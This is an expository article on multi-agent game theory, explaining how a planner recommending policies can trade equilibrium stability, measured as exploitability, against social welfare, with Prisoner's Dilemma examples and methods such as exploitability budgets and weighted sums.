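# Computing policies that trade off equilibrium stability against social welfare in multi-agent games

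## Why stability and welfare conflict

Game theory is the study of situations in which the result of each participant's choice depends on what the others choose. Some of these situations include a planner, who can recommend choices but not dictate them. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *MESOB*, set out to model an online marketplace that suggests to each advertiser how much to bid for an advertising slot. Wang and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Fragmented Obedient Equilibria in Routing Games*, study navigation services that suggest a route to each driver.

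Advertisers and drivers pursue their own interests and can ignore the planner's advice. The planner therefore wants a recommendation that is stable, meaning that nobody gains much by departing from it, and that also produces high total welfare. In many games no recommendation is best on both counts, so the planner has to give up some stability for more welfare, or some welfare for more stability.

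### Games, payoffs and equilibria

A game consists of a set of players, a list of actions for each player, and a payoff function for each player, which assigns a number to every combination of actions. Each player prefers higher payoffs. Players may also choose at random, using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over a player's actions. When choices are random, players compare their expected payoffs, which are averages weighted by probability. More generally, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation a player might meet. A game with a single round has only one situation, so a policy is a mixed strategy. A planner recommends a policy to every player, and the whole recommendation is usually called a "policy" too.

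The standard notion of stability is the Nash equilibrium, which the mathematician John Nash introduced in 1950. It is a set of policies, chosen independently, from which no single player gains by departing alone. In symbols, write x for the policies of all players, x_i for the policy of player i, and x_−i for the policies of everybody else. Then x is a Nash equilibrium if

u_i(x_i, x_−i) ≥ u_i(y_i, x_−i)

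for every player i and every alternative policy y_i, where u_i is player i's expected payoff. When the inequality fails, somebody has a profitable departure, and the size of the possible gain is the policy's exploitability, a quantity with several exact definitions.

Social welfare is the planner's measure of how well everyone does together. The simplest version, which the University of Edinburgh's *Inefficiency of Equilibria* (2026) uses, is the sum of the players' expected payoffs:

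SW(x) = u_1(x) + u_2(x) + … + u_n(x).

Adding players' payoffs makes sense only if a unit of payoff is worth about as much to one player as to another. Roughgarden and Tardos (2007), in *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria*, note that payoffs are sometimes abstract numbers that express only a player's own ranking of outcomes. A numerical measure of the social good is easier to justify when payoffs represent concrete quantities such as money or delay.

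### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the best-known game in which individual and collective interests conflict. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below come from *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026), with the row player's payoff listed first in each cell.

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
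|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| **Row player defects** | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

Consider the row player. If the column player cooperates, defecting pays 1 and cooperating pays 0.6. If the column player defects, defecting pays 0.2 and cooperating pays nothing. Defecting is better in both cases, and randomising does not change this. Suppose the row player cooperates with probability p and the column player with probability q. By switching to certain defection, the row player would gain

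0.2 × p × (1 + q),

which is zero only when p is zero. The game is symmetric, so the same holds for the column player, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Its social welfare is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

The best outcome is mutual cooperation, with a welfare of 1.2. It is not stable, because either player can gain 0.4 by deviating alone, which raises their payoff from 0.6 to 1.

Stability and welfare conflict because each player's payoff leaves out the harm to the other. A player who abandons mutual cooperation gains 0.4 but lowers the other's payoff by 0.6, so welfare falls by 0.2. The other player, now left with a payoff of 0, gains 0.2 by defecting too. This lowers the first defector's payoff by 0.8, so welfare falls by a further 0.6. Both players would prefer to return to cooperation together, as Liu and colleagues note, but the definition of Nash equilibrium covers only deviations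 by one player at a time.

Traffic can have the same structure. Roughgarden and Tardos retell an example that Arthur Pigou published in 1920. Two roads lead from one town to another. The first always takes an hour. The second takes a fraction of an hour equal to the fraction of drivers who use it, so it takes half an hour if half of them do. The second road is never slower than the first, so every driver takes it, and everybody travels for an hour. An equal split would reduce the average to 45 minutes, but any driver on the first road could then save nearly half an hour by switching. *When Competition Helps* (Geffner, Karpas and Tennenholtz, 2025) notes that a central traffic planner with enough data can compute the routing that minimises total travel time, but the drivers still need a reason to comply with it.

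### What stability costs

Researchers usually express the welfare lost to stability as a ratio. The price of anarchy compares the best possible outcome with the worst equilibrium:

price of anarchy = highest welfare of any policy ÷ lowest welfare of any Nash equilibrium.

The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead:

price of stability = highest welfare of any policy ÷ highest welfare of any Nash equilibrium.

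With these formulas, both ratios are at least 1 when welfare is positive, and a ratio of 1 means that no welfare is lost. The Prisoner's Dilemma has a single equilibrium, so both ratios equal 1.2 ÷ 0.4 = 3. Roughgarden and Tardos instead put the equilibrium in the numerator, as do Liu and colleagues in their result on the price of stability. Under that convention, both ratios for the Prisoner's Dilemma are one third.

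The price of anarchy and the price of stability can differ when a game has several equilibria. In an example from the University of Edinburgh lecture, two drivers choose between a road that always costs 2 and a road whose cost equals the number of drivers on it. If they take different roads, the total cost is 3, the minimum possible. This is an equilibrium because the driver on the first road would still have a cost of 2 after switching. If both take the second road, each has a cost of 2 and can't reduce it by switching, so this is also an equilibrium, with a total cost of 4. For costs, the ratios are conventionally calculated by dividing the equilibrium cost by the optimal cost, so they are always at least 1. The price of anarchy is therefore 4/3 and the price of stability is 1.

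In this game, a planner can recommend the split, which has the lowest total cost and gives neither driver a reason to deviate. More generally, stability and welfare conflict only when the price of stability is above 1. The price of anarchy can be high even without this conflict, because players left to themselves might settle on a bad equilibrium when a good one exists. A recommendation may be enough to lead them to the good one instead.

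Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues had this kind of recommendation in mind when they named the price of stability in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*. They observe that in most networks a protocol in effect proposes a solution to all the users, and each user can accept it or defect. The protocol's designer should therefore look for the best solution from which nobody will defect. In one of their examples, the optimum fails this test. Each of k users needs a connection. User i can have a private link at a cost of 1/i or join a shared link that costs slightly more than 1, split equally among those who use it. The total cost is lowest when everyone shares. But user k's share is then slightly more than 1/k, and the private link costs exactly 1/k, so user k leaves. The remaining k − 1 users now split the cost, which gives user k − 1 the same reason to leave,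 and so on until nobody shares. The only equilibrium costs 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k in total. With ten users that is about 2.9 times the optimum, and the ratio grows slowly as more users join.

### Policies between the equilibrium and the optimum

Both prices measure the gap between an equilibrium and the optimum, but they don't describe the policies in between. Guo and colleagues object to using them for a planner's problem because a planner needs to know how to strike a balance within that gap.

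Lowering the payoff for defecting alone in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 1 to 0.61, with the other payoffs unchanged, illustrates the objection. Defecting is still better whatever the other player does, mutual defection is still the only equilibrium, and the prices of anarchy and stability are both still 3. But a player now gains only 0.01 by leaving mutual cooperation, down from 0.4. If following advice is even slightly more convenient than ignoring it, a planner could probably get both players to cooperate by recommending it. Relying on the same recommendation in the original game would be much riskier.

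The original game also has a range of intermediate policies. For example, the planner can recommend that each player independently cooperate with the same probability.

| Probability of cooperating | Social welfare | Gain from defecting alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.675 | 0.063 |
| 0.5 | 0.900 | 0.150 |
| 0.75 | 1.075 | 0.263 |
| 1 | 1.200 | 0.400 |

As the probability of cooperation rises, the same gain in welfare brings a larger increase in temptation. Raising the probability from 0 to 0.25 adds 0.275 to welfare and about 0.06 to the temptation, while raising it from 0.75 to 1 adds only 0.125 to welfare and about 0.14 to the temptation. The price of stability, which is 3 here, does not show this change.

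Wang and Anastasopoulos compute intermediate policies of this kind for a small road network with three routes. In their model, drivers follow a recommended route unless they expect another to save them more than a fixed tolerance. When drivers choose for themselves, each has a travel cost of 1.5, while the lowest possible average is 1.25. When a single service advises everybody, a tolerance of 0.05 reduces the average to about 1.43, and a tolerance of 0.25 brings it close to the optimum. Competition between services can undo part of this benefit. With eight services, each minimising only its own customers' travel cost, the average at a tolerance of 0.25 was still about 1.39. The model assumes these tolerances, so the results don't establish how much tolerance real drivers have.

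### Three meanings of "Pareto"

The planner needs a way to compare compromises, and the usual standard is Pareto efficiency. An option is Pareto-efficient if no other option is at least as good on every criterion and strictly better on at least one. Writers on games apply this definition to three different lists of criteria, so a policy that is efficient on one list can be inefficient on another.

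Economists usually call an outcome efficient if no other outcome gives one player more without giving another less. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is inefficient because mutual cooperation gives both players more. The other three outcomes are efficient, including the two in which the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets nothing, since any change from those two that helped the cooperator would hurt the defector.

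A single player can also have several objectives. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of traffic signals at neighbouring intersections, where each controller wants to move many vehicles and also treat its queues fairly. A Pareto-Nash equilibrium is a set of policies at which no player, acting alone, can improve on one of their own objectives without doing worse on another. The idea goes back to work on games with vector payoffs by David Blackwell and Lloyd Shapley in the 1950s. It describes stability and does not take the group's welfare into account. When every player has just one objective, Pareto-Nash and Nash equilibria coincide, as Ismaili (2018) notes in *On Existence, Mixtures, Computation and Efficiency in Multi-objective Games*. The only Pareto-Nash equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma is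 therefore mutual defection, which is also the only outcome that is Pareto-inefficient with respect to the two players' payoffs.

Guo and colleagues define Pareto efficiency over the planner's two objectives, stability and welfare. A policy is Pareto-efficient if no other policy has welfare at least as high and exploitability at least as low, with one of the two strictly better. By this standard, mutual defection is efficient because every other policy in the game gives some player a reason to deviate. Mutual cooperation is also efficient because no other policy matches its welfare.

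A planner who can coordinate the players can do better than having each cooperate independently with probability one half. Suppose the planner tosses a fair coin to decide which player should cooperate and which should defect. Welfare is then always 1, and each player expects 0.5. A player who plans to defect whatever the coin shows expects 0.6, a gain of 0.1. Under the independent policy, expected welfare is 0.9 and the gain from defecting is 0.15, so the coin toss gives higher welfare and a smaller incentive to deviate.

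## Choosing how to measure stability and welfare

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, tossing a coin to decide who cooperates gave higher welfare and less temptation than having both players randomise independently. That comparison measured temptation by what one player could gain by deviating, and welfare by the sum of payoffs. Both players were in the same position under each policy, so total or average temptation would have given the same ranking. When players' positions differ, reasonable measures can rank policies in opposite orders, so the planner has to choose a measure before computing a policy.

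### The largest, total and average gain

The starting point is the most that player i could gain by departing alone from the policy x:

g_i(x) = max over y_i of u_i(y_i, x_−i) − u_i(x).

In a one-round game, checking each fixed action is enough to find a player's largest gain from deviating, because a mixed strategy's expected payoff is an average of its actions' expected payoffs and can't exceed the best of them. When players randomise independently, this gain is never negative, since a player can always keep to the recommended policy.

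Researchers combine the individual gains in three ways:

largest gain = max over i of g_i(x)

total gain (NashConv) = g_1(x) + g_2(x) + … + g_n(x)

average gain = NashConv ÷ n.

All three measures are zero exactly when x is a Nash equilibrium, and researchers call each of them "exploitability". *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) uses the word for the largest gain, while *Approximate exploitability* (2020) uses it for the average gain, so readers have to check the definition before comparing numbers. With two players, an average gain of ε means one player may gain as much as 2ε, as *Watermarked Game Solving via Perturbed Regret Minimization* (2026) notes. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), which reran published poker experiments, had to put its results on a single scale because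 earlier papers reported either the total or the average.

The difference grows with the number of players. Suppose in one game ten of 1,000 players could each gain 1 by departing and the rest could gain nothing. In a second game, all 1,000 players could each gain 0.01.

| | Ten players could gain 1 | Everyone could gain 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| **Largest gain** | 1 | 0.01 |
| **Total gain** | 10 | 10 |
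| **Average gain** | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The largest gain suits a planner who needs everybody to comply, or who promises each player that the advice is close to the best available. The average suits a planner who can accept losing a few players, and it allows comparisons between games of different sizes, but it can't distinguish the two games in the table. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016) uses a definition that can distinguish them, which requires that all but a fraction δ of the players gain at most ε. The first game meets this condition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01. Most results on very large populations bound the average gain, so they have the same problem as the average. Djete and Touzi (2026), in *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games*, object that such bounds allow rare but large gains, and they prove bounds that hold for every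 player.

The total is useful mainly because it is easier to minimise. The largest gain usually depends on one player at a time, so an algorithm that reduces it can keep switching between players. Ganzfried tried both objectives on a simplified three-player poker game with five cards. After 20,000 steps, the largest gain was 0.0016 when he minimised the total and 0.0236 when he minimised the largest gain directly. He therefore minimises the total but reports the largest gain.

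This substitution works when the aim is an equilibrium, because both measures are zero there. That reason doesn't apply to a planner who accepts some exploitability in return for welfare. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, one policy has both players cooperate with probability one half, and another has the row player cooperate while the column player defects. Under the second policy, only the row player has a reason to deviate.

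| | Both cooperate with probability ½ | Row cooperates, column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Social welfare** | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| **Largest gain** | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| **Total gain** | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| **Average gain** | 0.15 | 0.1 |

If we measure instability by the players' total or average gain from deviating, the one-sided policy is better on both stability and welfare, so the first policy is not Pareto-efficient. Neither policy is better on both if we use the largest gain instead. A planner who minimises the total for convenience may therefore choose a policy that concentrates all the incentive to deviate on a few players.

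### Independent or coordinated play

A planner can draw all players' actions from a joint distribution π and privately tell each player only their own action, so players need not randomise independently. The plan's stability depends on when players decide whether to follow it.

If players decide after hearing their recommendation, the relevant notion is correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. The plan π is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player i, every recommended action a_i and every alternative b_i,

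Σ π(a_i, a_−i) × [u_i(b_i, a_−i) − u_i(a_i, a_−i)] ≤ 0,

where the sum runs over the other players' actions a_−i. In words, no recommendation gives the player who receives it a reason to do something else.

If players must decide beforehand, the condition is weaker. A plan is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would rather commit to a fixed action than follow whatever recommendation comes:

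E[u_i(b_i, a_−i)] ≤ E[u_i(a)] for every player i and action b_i,

where E is the average over combinations a drawn from π. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse one. *Evolutionary Dynamics and Φ-Regret Minimization in Games* (2021) explains this ordering by the departures that each notion allows. A player who has heard the recommendation can tailor the departure to it, so a correlated equilibrium has to withstand more departures.

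In the coin-toss plan, a player who commits to defecting before the toss gains 0.1. After the toss, the player whose turn it is to cooperate knows that the other will defect, and can gain 0.2 by defecting too. If each player is willing to forgo a gain of up to 0.15, the plan is stable when players must commit before the toss, but not when they can wait for the result.

A coarse correlated equilibrium can also be a plan that makes little sense. Suppose two friends want to meet at one of two cafés, and meeting is worth 1 to each. Each can walk directly or take a detour that costs 0.1. A planner tosses a coin to choose the café and sends both friends there by the detour, so each gets 0.9. A friend who instead commits in advance to walking directly to one café expects only 0.5. The plan is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though the detour is worse than the direct route whatever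 the other friend does. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a friend who has heard which café to go to would skip the detour. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, show more generally that coarse correlated equilibria can consist entirely of such dominated actions. How much this matters depends on the game. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) examines pricing games in which coarse correlated equilibria contain only prices near the Nash equilibrium under one model of demand, but can include dominated prices under another.

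Under the café plan, even the best advance commitment loses 0.4, so exploitability in the coarse sense is −0.4. Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Mirror Descent Either Converges to Nash or to Strong Coarse Correlated Equilibria*, call such plans "strong" and argue that they are more self-enforcing because players lose by departing from them. Exploitability can therefore be negative when a planner coordinates play.

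A navigation service should use the correlated notion of stability, because drivers see the suggested route before deciding whether to follow it. The coarse notion fits an advertiser who hands a month's bidding to an automated service and never sees the individual bids beforehand. Liu and colleagues use the coarse notion for their frontier between exploitability and welfare, largely because it keeps the computation manageable.

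### Gains by groups

All of these measures consider one player departing at a time, but players who can talk to each other may depart together. Aumann's strong Nash equilibrium, from 1959, rules out any joint departure that benefits every member of the departing group. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no such equilibrium, because any plan that sometimes recommends cooperation gives at least one player a reason to defect alone, and constant mutual defection gives both players a reason to switch to cooperation together. Liu and colleagues point out that having a planner coordinate the players doesn't solve this problem.

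Coalition-proof equilibrium, which Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston proposed in 1987, is tested only against joint departures that the departing players would stick to. Mutual defection passes this test, because two players who agreed to cooperate would each be tempted to break the agreement. But a coalition-proof equilibrium may not exist once there are three players. Suppose each of three players names a partner and a way to split a prize of 1, and two players who name each other and the same split receive it. Under any recommendation, the two players with the lowest expected payoffs get at most 2/3 between them in expectation, so they can agree on a split of the whole prize that gives both more. If nobody could gain by departing alone before, neither of these two can gain by abandoning the new agreement alone, so every candidate equilibrium fails the test.

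Liu and colleagues respond by minimising the gains of groups, since eliminating them may be impossible. For a joint plan π, they define coalition exploitability as

max over S and b_S of (1 ÷ |S|) × Σ E[u_i(b_S, a_−S) − u_i(a)],

where S is a group of players that might depart together, |S| is its size, b_S is a joint action for its members, and the sum runs over those members. A minimum average-strong equilibrium is a plan that makes this quantity as small as possible. At least one such plan always exists in a finite game.

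In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the coin toss balances stability against welfare. Under the coin toss, one player can gain 0.1 by defecting, and the pair can gain an average of 0.1 by moving to mutual cooperation, which raises each expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.6. The possible gains are larger under the other two outcomes: the pair can gain an average of 0.4 by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, and a single player can gain 0.4 by defecting from mutual cooperation.

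Group gains can also distinguish between equilibria that individual gains can't. The Stag Hunt has two Nash equilibria, both with zero exploitability, but one is better for both players. The standard learning algorithms that Liu and colleagues tested settled on the worse equilibrium, while their method reached the better one. In larger random games, the same algorithms produced play that was increasingly vulnerable to joint deviations by pairs of players.

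Averaging gains within a group assumes that its members can compensate one another. If they can't, a departure that raises one member's payoff by 1 and lowers another's by 0.5 still counts as a threat, because the average gain is 0.25, even though the second member would refuse to take part. The planner also has to decide which groups could realistically form. Rival advertisers who share an agency might coordinate their bids, but thousands of strangers on a motorway probably can't choose their routes together.

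### What a small tolerance means

An exploitability of 0.01 indicates stability only if a gain of 0.01 is too small to act on. It may be too small if departing takes effort or money, for example to find a better action or change a price. If this is equivalent to a payoff loss of c_i for player i, the player has no reason to leave as long as g_i(x) ≤ c_i. If c_i varies a great deal between players, the planner should look at the largest value of g_i(x) − c_i. The gain and the loss also need to cover the same time period, because a gain of 0.01 a day makes up for a one-off loss of 1 after 100 days.

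Tolerances can be absolute or relative. *The complexity of approximate Nash equilibrium in congestion games with negative delays* (2011) uses a relative tolerance, under which a player keeps their strategy if switching would save no more than a given share of their current cost. With a tolerance of 10%, a driver ignores savings of up to one minute on a ten-minute trip and up to 12 minutes on a two-hour trip. Measuring time in seconds doesn't change which savings a driver ignores, but adding a fixed cost to every trip does.

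A tolerance can also represent uncertainty about the payoffs. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, show that if a policy is an exact Nash equilibrium of a game whose payoffs differ from the model's by at most ε/2, no player can gain more than ε by departing from it in the model. The converse holds for deterministic policies, because raising each player's payoff from the recommended action by ε/2 and lowering the payoffs from departing by ε/2 removes any gain of up to ε.

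The converse fails for policies that randomise. Suppose one action's payoff is always 1 higher than another's, and a policy uses the worse action with probability 0.01. The expected loss is only 0.01, but no small error in the payoffs would make the worse action attractive. *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023) describes a stricter notion, the well-supported approximate equilibrium, which requires every action the policy uses to have an expected payoff within ε of the best. This standard is safer for a planner who draws the action and then announces it, since a player who hears the bad recommendation could gain 1 by ignoring it.

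A policy with low exploitability can still be far from any exact equilibrium, as Blum, Shelton and Koller (2011) warn in *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games*. For example, in the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which a lone defector receives 0.61, mutual cooperation has an exploitability of only 0.01 but three times the welfare of the only equilibrium. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats such differences in payoff as a drawback of approximate equilibria. For a planner, they are also the reason to accept some exploitability, because the extra welfare comes from them.

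Exploitability measures only the gain from the first deviation. In the same game, once one player deviates for a gain of 0.01, the other can gain 0.2 by deviating too. A planner who relies on a small tolerance should therefore check how large the gains become after a few players have deviated.

### Radner's result on long games

Roy Radner showed in 1980 that a small tolerance can make a large difference. In any finite repetition of the Prisoner's Dilemma, exact Nash equilibria lead to defection in every round, and so do correlated equilibria, as *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* notes. Both players defect in the last round because there is no future cooperation to protect. The same reasoning then applies to the round before, and so on back to the first.

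Radner's *Collusive Behavior in Noncooperative Epsilon-Equilibria of Oligopolies with Long but Finite Lives* studies firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce and are content to get close to their best response. It finds that if the industry lasts long enough relative to the number of firms, there are approximate equilibria in which a cartel survives for any given length of time. If there are many firms relative to the industry's lifetime, all approximate equilibria are close to the competitive outcome.

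Mailath and colleagues explain the mechanism with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2 per round, defecting against a cooperator earns 3, and mutual defection earns nothing. Each player cooperates until somebody defects, then defects from then on. If players are patient enough, the only profitable deviation is to defect in the last round, for a gain of 1. Players discount later payoffs by a factor d per round, so a gain of 1 after N earlier rounds is worth d^N at the start. With d = 0.99 and N = 500, that is about 0.007, so a player with a tolerance of 0.01 would cooperate throughout.

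This depends on measuring the gain from the start of the game. A player who reaches the last round can gain 1 by deviating. Mailath and colleagues therefore propose measuring each gain when the player would deviate. By that standard, cooperation unravels for any tolerance below 1. Measuring from the start is appropriate if players commit to a full plan. If they can reconsider as they go, the planner should measure gains wherever they might do so.

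### Measuring welfare

The sum of payoffs weights every player's payoff equally. An alternative measure of welfare is the payoff of the worst-off player, min over i of u_i(x). The two measures can rank policies in opposite orders. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, moving from independent half-cooperation to the one-sided policy raises the sum from 0.9 to 1 but lowers the worst-off player's payoff from 0.45 to 0.

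With random policies, a planner who cares about the worst-off player also has to decide whether to measure welfare before or after the outcome is known. Suppose a coin toss gives one player 1 and the other 0. Each player expects 0.5 before the toss, so the minimum expected payoff is 0.5. One player always ends up with 0, so the expected minimum payoff is 0. The minimum expected payoff may be a reasonable measure if the planner tosses the coin every day and the results even out, while the expected minimum is more cautious if the toss happens only once.

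The sum requires comparing players' units of gain, and the worst-off measure requires comparing their payoff levels, but the game itself supplies neither comparison. Multiplying the row player's payoffs by ten leaves everyone's incentives and the Nash equilibrium unchanged, but the sum is now higher when the row player defects against a cooperator (10) than under mutual cooperation (6.6). Adding 1 to all the row player's payoffs instead leaves the ranking by sum unchanged but alters the ranking by worst-off player, so that the best policy by that measure becomes the one in which the row player cooperates and the column player defects, with a payoff of 1 for each.

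Exploitability also depends on how each player's payoffs are scaled. Multiplying one player's payoffs by ten multiplies that player's gains from deviating by ten, so a different player may now have the largest gain. Rescaling everyone's payoffs to run from 0 to 1 is common and convenient, but it treats the difference between best and worst outcomes as equally important to every player. Even when payoffs are in money, ten dollars may matter more to a small advertiser than to a large one.

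Some of the people affected may not be players. In the advertising market that Guo and colleagues model, the advertisers bid, but the recommendations also affect shoppers and the site that publishes the advertisements. They define welfare as F(V_1, …, V_K), where each V_k is a metric for one group of stakeholders and F combines the metrics. Their metrics are advertisers' return on spending, the publisher's revenue, and shoppers' clicks, which they use as a rough indicator of satisfaction. This definition can include everyone affected, but somebody has to choose F and so decide how to weigh the metrics against each other.

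A broader objection to all such formulas is that a single number doesn't show who loses. A policy that gives 90 people 1 each and takes 8 from each of 10 others raises the sum by 10. Ratios can hide even more. If one advertiser spends 100 and earns 200, and another spends 1 and earns 5, their combined return is 205 ÷ 101, or about 2.03. If the small advertiser's earnings fall to nothing, the combined return is still about 1.98.

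Measuring welfare by the worst-off player's payoff is only a partial remedy, because it ignores losses to everyone else. A planner can instead report payoffs by group alongside the total, or maximise the total subject to a minimum for each group. These minimums reduce the highest attainable total if they rule out the otherwise best policy, but they make that reduction explicit.

Low exploitability also does not protect players from bad outcomes. Under mutual defection, each player gets only 0.2 but cannot gain by switching, because cooperating alone would give them even less. If people can leave the market or stop using the service, the planner should include leaving as an action in the game. Otherwise a policy can appear stable when the people it harms are about to quit.

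## Combining the two objectives into one problem

Once the planner has chosen the measures, every policy x has two scores, its exploitability E(x) and its welfare W(x). Optimisation software usually works with a single score, so the planner has to combine the two objectives into one problem, a step known as scalarisation. Different methods of scalarisation can lead to different policies. Unless stated otherwise, E is the largest gain a player can make by deviating alone, W is the sum of payoffs, and players randomise independently.

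### The best equilibrium

The most cautious planner accepts no exploitability and looks for the equilibrium with the highest welfare:

maximise W(x) subject to E(x) = 0.

This is a bilevel problem, which means that one optimisation problem contains others. The planner maximises welfare, but only over policies in which each player is already maximising their own payoff, given what the others do. The planner doesn't have to specify a tolerance or any weights, but the formulation can produce only policies with zero exploitability. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it gives mutual defection, with a welfare of 0.4.

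Guo and colleagues object that the equilibrium condition compares a policy with infinitely many alternatives, which gives the problem infinitely many constraints. This objection is less serious for one-round games, where checking each player's fixed actions is enough. They also object that even the best equilibrium can have much lower welfare than the optimum, and no algorithm can fix that. The formulation therefore suits games like the Stag Hunt, in which an equilibrium has the highest possible welfare. It also suits players that will act on even the smallest gain, such as bidding programs that constantly search for a better bid.

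### An exploitability budget

A planner who can tolerate some exploitability can set an upper limit ε:

maximise W(x) subject to E(x) ≤ ε.

The planner has to specify only ε, which is in the same units as the payoffs and can come from an estimate of how much a player must give up to deviate. Setting ε to zero gives the equilibrium with the highest social welfare, and raising it traces out the exploitability-welfare frontier.

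This method can reach any efficient policy by setting the budget equal to that policy's exploitability. If another policy within that budget had higher welfare, the chosen policy would not be efficient. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder, 2026) states the general theorem for this approach, which optimisation researchers call the ε-constraint method.

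To find the frontier for the Prisoner's Dilemma, let both players cooperate independently with probability p. A player who follows this policy gets 0.6 if both cooperate, 1 if only the other does, 0.2 if neither does, and nothing otherwise. The expected payoff is

0.6p² + p(1 − p) + 0.2(1 − p)² = 0.2 + 0.6p − 0.2p².

Doubling this gives the welfare of the two players, 0.4 + 1.2p − 0.4p². A player who always defects instead expects p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.8p. The difference between the two payoffs is the exploitability:

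(0.2 + 0.8p) − (0.2 + 0.6p − 0.2p²) = 0.2p + 0.2p².

Welfare and exploitability both rise with p, so the planner should choose the highest p that the budget allows. With a budget of 0.1, solving p² + p − 0.5 = 0 gives a p of about 0.37 and a welfare of about 0.79.

| Exploitability budget | Probability of cooperating | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.400 |
| 0.05 | 0.207 | 0.631 |
| 0.1 | 0.366 | 0.786 |
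| 0.2 | 0.618 | 0.989 |
| 0.3 | 0.823 | 1.117 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.200 |

Giving both players the same probability of cooperating is best for most budgets, but unequal probabilities do slightly better for budgets between about 0.192 and 0.222. If the row player cooperates with probability p and the column player with a lower probability q, welfare is 0.4 + 0.6(p + q) − 0.4pq and the largest gain is 0.2p(1 + q). With a budget of exactly 0.2, the best policy is for the row player always to cooperate and the column player always to defect. This gives a welfare of 1, compared with 0.989 for equal probabilities in the table.

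A slightly tighter exploitability budget can also sharply reduce the best achievable welfare. In the version of the game where a lone defector receives 0.61, mutual cooperation has an exploitability of 0.01 and a welfare of 1.2. Tightening the budget from 0.01 to 0.009 rules out mutual cooperation, and the best remaining policy has both players cooperate less than 5% of the time, with a welfare of about 0.42. A planner who is unsure about the budget should therefore compute the best welfare for several budgets.

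De Weer and colleagues warn that a budget can be impossible to meet, or so generous that it has no effect. In a finite game, players who can randomise always have an equilibrium, so some policy meets any budget of zero or more. This may not be true if the planner recommends only fixed actions. Suppose two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Whatever the planner recommends, the loser would gain by switching. In the original Prisoner's Dilemma, raising the budget above 0.4 has no effect, because a budget of 0.4 already allows mutual cooperation.

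If two policies tie on welfare but have exploitabilities of 0.02 and 0.08, a budget of 0.1 allows both, and the software may return the more exploitable one. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to add a small term for the other objective. Here, that means maximising W(x) − ρE(x) under the same budget, with ρ small enough that it only breaks ties.

The budget is probably the best default for a planner who can estimate how large a gain players will ignore. Emmerich and Deutz (2024), in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, also consider a budget easier to control than gradually changing weights. A planner who has promised a minimum level of welfare can instead minimise exploitability subject to that constraint.

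### A weighted sum

Another option is to put a price on exploitability and subtract it from welfare:

maximise λ1 × W(x) − λ2 × E(x).

The planner specifies two positive weights, but only their ratio r = λ2 ÷ λ1 affects the result. This ratio is the amount of welfare the planner would give up to reduce exploitability by 1. Any policy that maximises the weighted sum is efficient, because a policy that was better on one objective and no worse on the other would have a higher weighted sum. But some efficient policies may not maximise the weighted sum for any choice of weights.

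For example, consider a planner who has only three policies to choose from.

| Policy | Exploitability | Welfare | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4λ1 − 0.5λ2 |
| **C** | 1 | 1 | λ1 − λ2 |

A, B and C are all efficient, because each increase in welfare comes with an increase in exploitability. B scores at least as high as A only if λ1 is at least 1.25 times λ2, and at least as high as C only if λ1 is at most 0.83 times λ2. No weights satisfy both conditions, so maximizing the weighted sum never selects B, whereas maximizing welfare with an exploitability budget of 0.5 does.

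On a graph of welfare against exploitability, B lies below the straight line from A to C. Policies with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, so A or C scores higher than B whatever that line's slope. The same thing happens whenever welfare rises at an increasing rate as exploitability increases. Emmerich and Deutz give the example of enclosing a large area with little fencing. Squares of every size are efficient, but area grows faster than perimeter, so whatever the weights, a large enough square scores higher than any given square.

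The running example has this problem too. If both players cooperate with the same probability, the weighted sum is highest at

p = (6 − r) ÷ (4 + 2r),

or at the nearest limit if this falls outside the range from 0 to 1. The planner should therefore recommend mutual defection when r is 6 or more and mutual cooperation when r is 2/3 or less. When r is between 1.2 and 2, however, the one-sided policy scores higher than any policy with equal probabilities. As a result, the weighted sum misses all the efficient policies with an exploitability strictly between 0.15 and 0.2, or between 0.2 and about 0.26. Moving r from just above 2 to just below it changes the recommendation abruptly, from having both players cooperate about half the time to having one always cooperate and the other always defect.

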